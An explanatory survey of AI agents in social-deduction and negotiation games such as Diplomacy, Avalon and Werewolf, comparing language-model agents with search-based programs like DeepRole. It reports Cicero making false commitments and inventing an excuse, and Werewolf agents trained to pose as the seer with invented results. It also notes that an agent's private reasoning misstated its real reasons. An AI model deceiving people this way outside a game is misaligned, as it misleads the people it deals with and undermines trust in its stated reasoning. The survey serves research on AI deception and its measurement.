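*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, the first program to play Diplomacy at a human level. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game.

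Cicero divides the work between a planner and a language model. The planner uses the conversation to infer what the other players believe and intend, then chooses moves. The language model writes messages to support those moves. It has 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) points out that Cicero needed extensive training on human games.

Cicero seems to have won mostly because of its planner. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, totaling more than 200 hours of human play. They translated the messages into a formal notation for meaning to separate talk about moves from the rest of the conversation. Cicero consistently outplayed the people but had difficulty deceiving and persuading them.

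Cicero did lie, though. *AI Deception* describes a game in which Cicero, playing France, made a commitment it never intended to keep. On another occasion, after a ten-minute outage, it explained its absence by saying it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

These lies probably have different origins. A false promise about a move could come from the planner. Anyone with Cicero's logs could check this by comparing the promise with the move the planner had chosen at that moment. But the planner chooses only moves on the board, so the lie about the girlfriend presumably came from the language model, which had learned to write like human players. If so, this lie would not count as deception even in the functional sense, because no programmer, search or reward had selected it for helping to win games.

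### AvalonBench, 2023

Light, Cai and colleagues (2023) directly compared early language models with hand-written programs in *AvalonBench*. They ran five-player games of Avalon among rule-based bots, then replaced one bot with a language model. The bots that play ordinary Resistance members rule out pairs of spies that the mission results contradict, as does LogicBot, one of DeepRole's opponents. The bots ignore votes and conversation.

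| Role of the tested player | Rule-based bot | GPT-3.5, silent | GPT-3.5, talking | Llama 2, talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assassin | 61.8% | 26.7% | 66.7% | 30.0% |
| Ordinary Resistance member | 38.2% | 11.1% | 22.2% | 13.3% |

The bots played 1,000 games, but GPT-3.5 played only 30 in each condition and Llama 2 only 10, so the language models' win rates are rough estimates. Some, such as 22.2 per cent, do not correspond to a whole number of wins in 30 games.

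Without conversation, GPT-3.5 did much worse than a simple rule-based bot in both roles. With conversation, it did about as well as the bot when it was the Assassin. It never won by making three missions fail, which the bots managed in 43 per cent of games. All its wins came from naming Merlin, which it did correctly two times in three. The rule-based Merlin could not talk, so Light and colleagues had another copy of GPT-3.5 write its messages, and they suspect that those messages gave Merlin away.

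As an ordinary Resistance member, the talking GPT-3.5 correctly judged which team each player was on 76 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the bot, but it won less often. It apparently learned something from the conversation but didn't use it to vote sensibly.

When GPT-3.5 played all five roles, the spies won 83 per cent of 60 games, even though they often revealed that they were spies. Light and colleagues say they instructed the spies not to do this, but one of the prompts they print also includes an instruction to every player: "do not pretend to be other roles throughout the game". A spy cannot follow that instruction and pass as innocent, so some spies may have revealed themselves more because they were obeying the prompt than because they were unable to deceive.

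Nobody seems to have published AvalonBench scores for newer models, though they would very probably do better. Later tests mostly compare language models with one another. In *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), for example, the opponents in Avalon ran on GPT-5.4, and an agent that builds a library of skills came within about one percentage point of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. These results don't show how much better any of the three is than a simple bot.

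### Tree search and self-play return

In *Strategist* (2024), the next system by Light, Cai and colleagues, the language model writes a short Python function that estimates each player's chance of winning from a given position. The model is no longer asked to pick moves. A tree search looks ahead and uses the function to evaluate the positions it reaches, as DeepRole's search did with its neural networks.

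The program improves these functions by having them play against one another. It picks the positions where a function's estimate differed most from the search result, describes them in words, and asks the language model for ideas for improving the function. It puts the ideas in a queue and chooses which to try next with much the same formula that ISMCTS uses to choose moves.

In games with conversation, the language model first reads the discussion and adjusts the probability that each player is a spy or Merlin. The search then chooses a move, and the language model writes a speech to support it. This applies Cicero's division of labour to a game with hidden roles.

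Strategist also includes the nearest thing to a match with DeepRole. Light and colleagues adapted DeepRole's method to their setting and had the adaptation compete with Strategist in Avalon. Strategist won 44 per cent of its games and the DeepRole adaptation won 33 per cent, with standard errors of a few points. Strategist also beat an adaptation of the Go program AlphaGo, by 38 per cent to 30.

Each method had only 160 games of self-play to learn from. The original DeepRole trained on 5.4 million solved situations, and Light and colleagues found that the reinforcement-learning methods improved with more data. The language model's training text also presumably included material about Avalon, while the neural networks started with no knowledge of the game. The result shows that a language model can write a useful evaluation after very little self-play, but it is weak evidence about how DeepRole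 would perform with its full training data.

Ten graduate students, most of them experienced players, then played six-player Avalon, each with five Strategist agents. The students won 36.7 per cent of games and Strategist 33.3 per cent, with standard errors of 8.9 and 6.1 points, so either could be much better than the other. The students played ten games with conversation and thirty without. The published win rates come from thirty games, so they are probably from the silent games and are little evidence of how well Strategist talks.

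The students rated Strategist better than people at concealment and worse at reasoning and cooperation. Its votes varied less from role to role than people's did, particularly when it was Merlin. Light and colleagues interpret this as strategic randomization, but if an agent voted erratically in every role, its role would also be hard to infer. West and Fendt raised the same difficulty about DeepRole's Merlin.

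### Beliefs kept outside the language model

*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) includes a puzzle in which two of five players are spies. A mission by Alice and Bob fails, and so does a mission by Carol and Dave. Each team must have contained one spy, so Eve, who went on neither mission, is innocent. Two smaller versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, failed to deduce this. DeepRole's deduction step would have ruled Eve out as a spy by deleting six of the ten possible pairs of spies, including every pair that contained her.

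Rahimirad and colleagues therefore built an agent, GRAIL, that keeps its beliefs in a factor graph, which connects each unknown role to the evidence about it and to fixed rules, such as that exactly two of the six players are spies. A small neural network, trained on records of more than 100,000 human games, uses the proposals, votes and mission results to estimate how likely each player is to be a spy. GRAIL so models how people play, whereas DeepRole and Whitehouse's programs assumed that everyone searched the way they did.

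In GRAIL, the language model reads the chat and outputs only whether suspicion of a player should rise, fall or stay the same. GRAIL then moves that player's starting probability up or down from 0.5 by a set amount, which is small early in the game and larger later. GRAIL approves a team only if every member is more likely to be innocent than not. The language model also writes GRAIL's messages based on its beliefs about the players.

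GRAIL plays only for the Resistance, in a version of Avalon without Merlin, so it never has to conceal anything. Teams of four GRAILs won 75 per cent of 80 games against four kinds of spies. Teams of the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, won 71 per cent and produced more than ten times as much text. The difference in win rate could easily be due to chance. When GRAIL ignored the chat and used a model with 8 billion parameters, it still won 75 per cent of 40 games. This suggests that in games among programs, the part of GRAIL that resembles the older agents accounted for most of its success.

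People were harder opponents than other programs. In a trial with novices, two human spies played against three agents and one human Resistance member, and the participants did not know that any of the players were programs. The Resistance won 10 of 15 games with GRAIL and 4 of 15 with OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, a difference that fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054). The researchers chose o4-mini over DeepSeek-R1 because they wanted a fast, dependable rival, although o4-mini had done much worse in the games among programs.

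GRAIL's votes distinguished good teams from bad ones more accurately than people's votes did. But no all-human Resistance took part, so the trial does not show whether three people would have won more or fewer games in GRAIL's place. GRAIL remained less certain about human spies than about language-model spies, and the chat helped it more. Rahimirad and colleagues conclude that the people were better at deceiving than the language models.

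### Learning what to say in Werewolf

A language model may correctly describe the best strategy without being able to follow it. In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-4 to work out the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors and then choose an action. In all 100 games it correctly gave the equilibrium probability of each action as one third, but it chose rock too often. In Werewolf, a similar bias made a language-model werewolf attack player 0 on the first night more often than it attacked any other player.

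In the agent built by Xu and colleagues, a language model estimates each player's role and reliability, then proposes several different actions or statements. A separate, smaller network picks one. Xu and colleagues trained this network with reinforcement learning, in games against earlier versions of itself and against language models with fixed styles of play. The Q-learning agents of Kajiwara and colleagues had also learned what to claim, but they chose from a short list written in advance.

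For comparison, Xu and colleagues built an agent that learns to choose from a fixed list of 13 actions, such as claiming to be the seer, and uses a language model to put the choice into words. Apart from the wording step, this is roughly a learning AIWolf agent. The main agent, which has open-ended candidates, did better on both sides. But the fixed-list agent also lacked the step that estimates roles. Removing that step from another version of the main agent lowered its performance by six or seven percentage points, so the open-ended candidates may explain only part of the gap.

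In a trial with 160 people, each game had six humans and one AI player. The table shows each AI player's win rate, with margins of error in brackets.

| Seventh player | On the village's side | As a werewolf |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 29% (6) | 54% (8) |
| Language model with trained policy | 36% (5) | 67% (6) |
| Person | 38% (7) | 66% (8) |

The trained agent did about as well as an average person, and better than the language model alone. The samples are too small to rule out moderate differences between any two of the three, but the trained agent also came out ahead when the other six players were copies of it. As in DeepRole's trial, people knew which player was the program, but unlike DeepRole, this program had to talk.

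CFR was used for Werewolf again in 2025. It needs a finite list of actions, which open conversation does not provide. In *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025) had a language model play against itself and converted each statement into numbers representing its meaning. They grouped similar statements, treated each group as a single action, and applied CFR to the simplified game. Then they trained the language model to favour the kinds of statement that CFR ranked higher, collected new statements from it, and repeated the process.

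At first, one group of werewolf statements consisted of accidental confessions. Training that selected statements for winning eliminated this group and produced new ones, in which a werewolf posed as the seer and invented results, or defended its partner and accused someone else.

The researchers call the resulting strategies near-optimal, but CFR does not guarantee this in a seven-player game, for the same reason that it did not in DeepRole. The simplified game also treats all statements in a group as interchangeable, though one invented seer result may be much more believable than another.

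A separate decision-making policy may not always be necessary. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025) trains a 72-billion-parameter language model directly on nine-player Werewolf. The agent won 61 per cent of games on average against opponents that included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an agent that combined a language model with a reinforcement-learning policy.

### When winning is the only reward

DeepRole learned to play well from wins and losses alone, but the same reward has been much less dependable for language models. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss in six games. Its average reward rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 in Avalon, but in Werewolf it peaked at 0.88 and ended at 0.38.

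A single result at the end of a long conversation gives a language model little information about which statements or votes helped. DeepRole had an easier problem because its search estimated the value of a position at every proposal.

Zhang and colleagues had more success with narrower rewards. They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for identifying players' teams from a record of an Avalon game, and its accuracy rose from 55 to 78 per cent. Calling everyone innocent in a five-player game would be right 60 per cent of the time. The Crewmates in *Hidden Agenda* had needed similar help, a practice task in which they predicted who the Impostor was. The language-model results come from models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and much larger ones might need less help.

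### Still no match with DeepRole

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a hidden-role match between a language model and either the original DeepRole or ISMCTS. Rahimirad and colleagues mention DeepRole as a predecessor but did not play against it. Rule-based Werewolf players have played against language models in the AIWolf contest and won a respectable share of their games, but they did not use search or CFR.

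*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) matched language models against GTO Wizard AI, a specialised poker program, and all of them lost. On a scale where zero means breaking even, GPT-5.3 scored −16 at its highest reasoning setting, GPT-4o scored −61 (about as bad as folding every hand), and GPT-4 scored −136. Stronger models have come out since, and poker has neither hidden teams nor conversation, so these results are only a hint about how a silent game of Avalon might go.

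A good test in Avalon would repeat Serrino and colleagues' fifth-seat experiment with DeepRole and a language model each taking the fifth seat, and allow conversation in half the games. The silent games would show how well each program judges, and the games with conversation would show how much talking adds. To detect a difference of five percentage points reliably, each program would need roughly 1,600 games in each condition, whereas many of the language-model experiments described above used between 10 and 100 games.

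### What researchers can now study

AIWolf's formal language allowed only one wording for each claim, so researchers could not use it to study whether a more polite accusation wins more votes. The Werewolf agents in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) use the same language model to choose a formal statement, much like an AIWolf message, and then to put it into ordinary words. Researchers can therefore keep the content fixed, change the wording and look for an effect on the votes.

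Language-model players can also be too easy to persuade. Rahimirad and colleagues found that a Llama model with 405 billion parameters did worse for the Resistance than one with 70 billion, because it gave in when spies asked to join a team. DeepRole did not have this weakness because it did not read chat.

Language models can also be used to test a theorem about conversation. Braverman and colleagues proved that talking cannot help citizens in the simplest form of Mafia if the mafiosi imitate them perfectly. *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies* (2026) compares groups of language models with exact mathematical baselines. In all nine combinations of players tested, the majority did better when everyone spoke at the same time than when no one spoke, but taking turns removed most of the advantage. The combinations ranged from 8 to 46 players, according to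 *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026).

The most likely explanation is that the mafiosi imitated citizens imperfectly and revealed clues to their role, although silent groups might also have voted worse than chance. The mafiosi seldom lied, and those who told the most obvious lie, that they were citizens, were voted out more often than those who did not.

Many language-model agents write private reasoning that researchers can compare with what the agents say in public. Light and colleagues give an example from Strategist, whose agents fill in a private worksheet before they speak. An agent playing Merlin is told in its prompt that players 2 and 4 are the spies. On the worksheet, it writes that it suspects them because they supported the same team, which cannot be its real reason because it already knew they were spies.

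Its speech then describes suspicious voting patterns, although nobody has voted yet. It also casts doubt on players 1 and 2, although player 1 is innocent and the agent wants player 1 on its team. The worksheet included a question about which voting patterns the agent had observed, so the false statement was probably a confused answer to that question rather than an attempt to mislead. An agent's private reasoning helps distinguish lies from confusion, but it is not a reliable record of why the agent acted. The planning agents of Eger and Martens did not have this problem, because they chose each statement by calculating its effect on the other players' beliefs.

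A language model can play without training for the specific game. *Democratizing Diplomacy* provides software that lets any language model play the full game, including the negotiations. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), each Avalon player receives only a few sentences about its role. The instructions for Morgana, a spy, include "Deceive and sabotage!", so a lie by Morgana would show that the model can deceive on request. Testing whether it deceives without being told to would require instructions that give only the rules and the goal.

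### What became harder to check

DeepRole's belief is a list of 60 probabilities that add up to one, and anyone can inspect it after each move. Language-model agents usually represent their beliefs less precisely. Strategist keeps a separate probability for each player, which cannot express that exactly one of players 1 and 2 is a spy. GRAIL asks its language model only for the direction of a change in belief, because language models often handle numbers badly.

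Lies are also harder to count in natural language than in AIWolf's formal language, because someone has to decide what each sentence means. Researchers often give that job to another language model. Rahimirad and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to find statements that contradicted the game state, and it agreed with human judges 95 per cent of the time. That is good enough for common errors, but if only one message in fifty is a lie, a judge that is wrong about one in twenty could make more mistakes than there are lies.

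Other researchers can recompute DeepRole's strategy from its networks and check how often it would make a given move. Companies change and withdraw their language models, so an agent built on one may stop behaving as it did in the published games. Strategist partly avoids this problem because its Python functions stay the same and people can read them.

The older agents also had objectives that researchers knew exactly. DeepRole's only objective, for example, was to win. A language model has learned to imitate human writing, follow instructions and please its users before it plays a game, so a spy that confesses may be following a badly written prompt, and a Resistance member may let a spy onto the team because it was trained to be agreeable.
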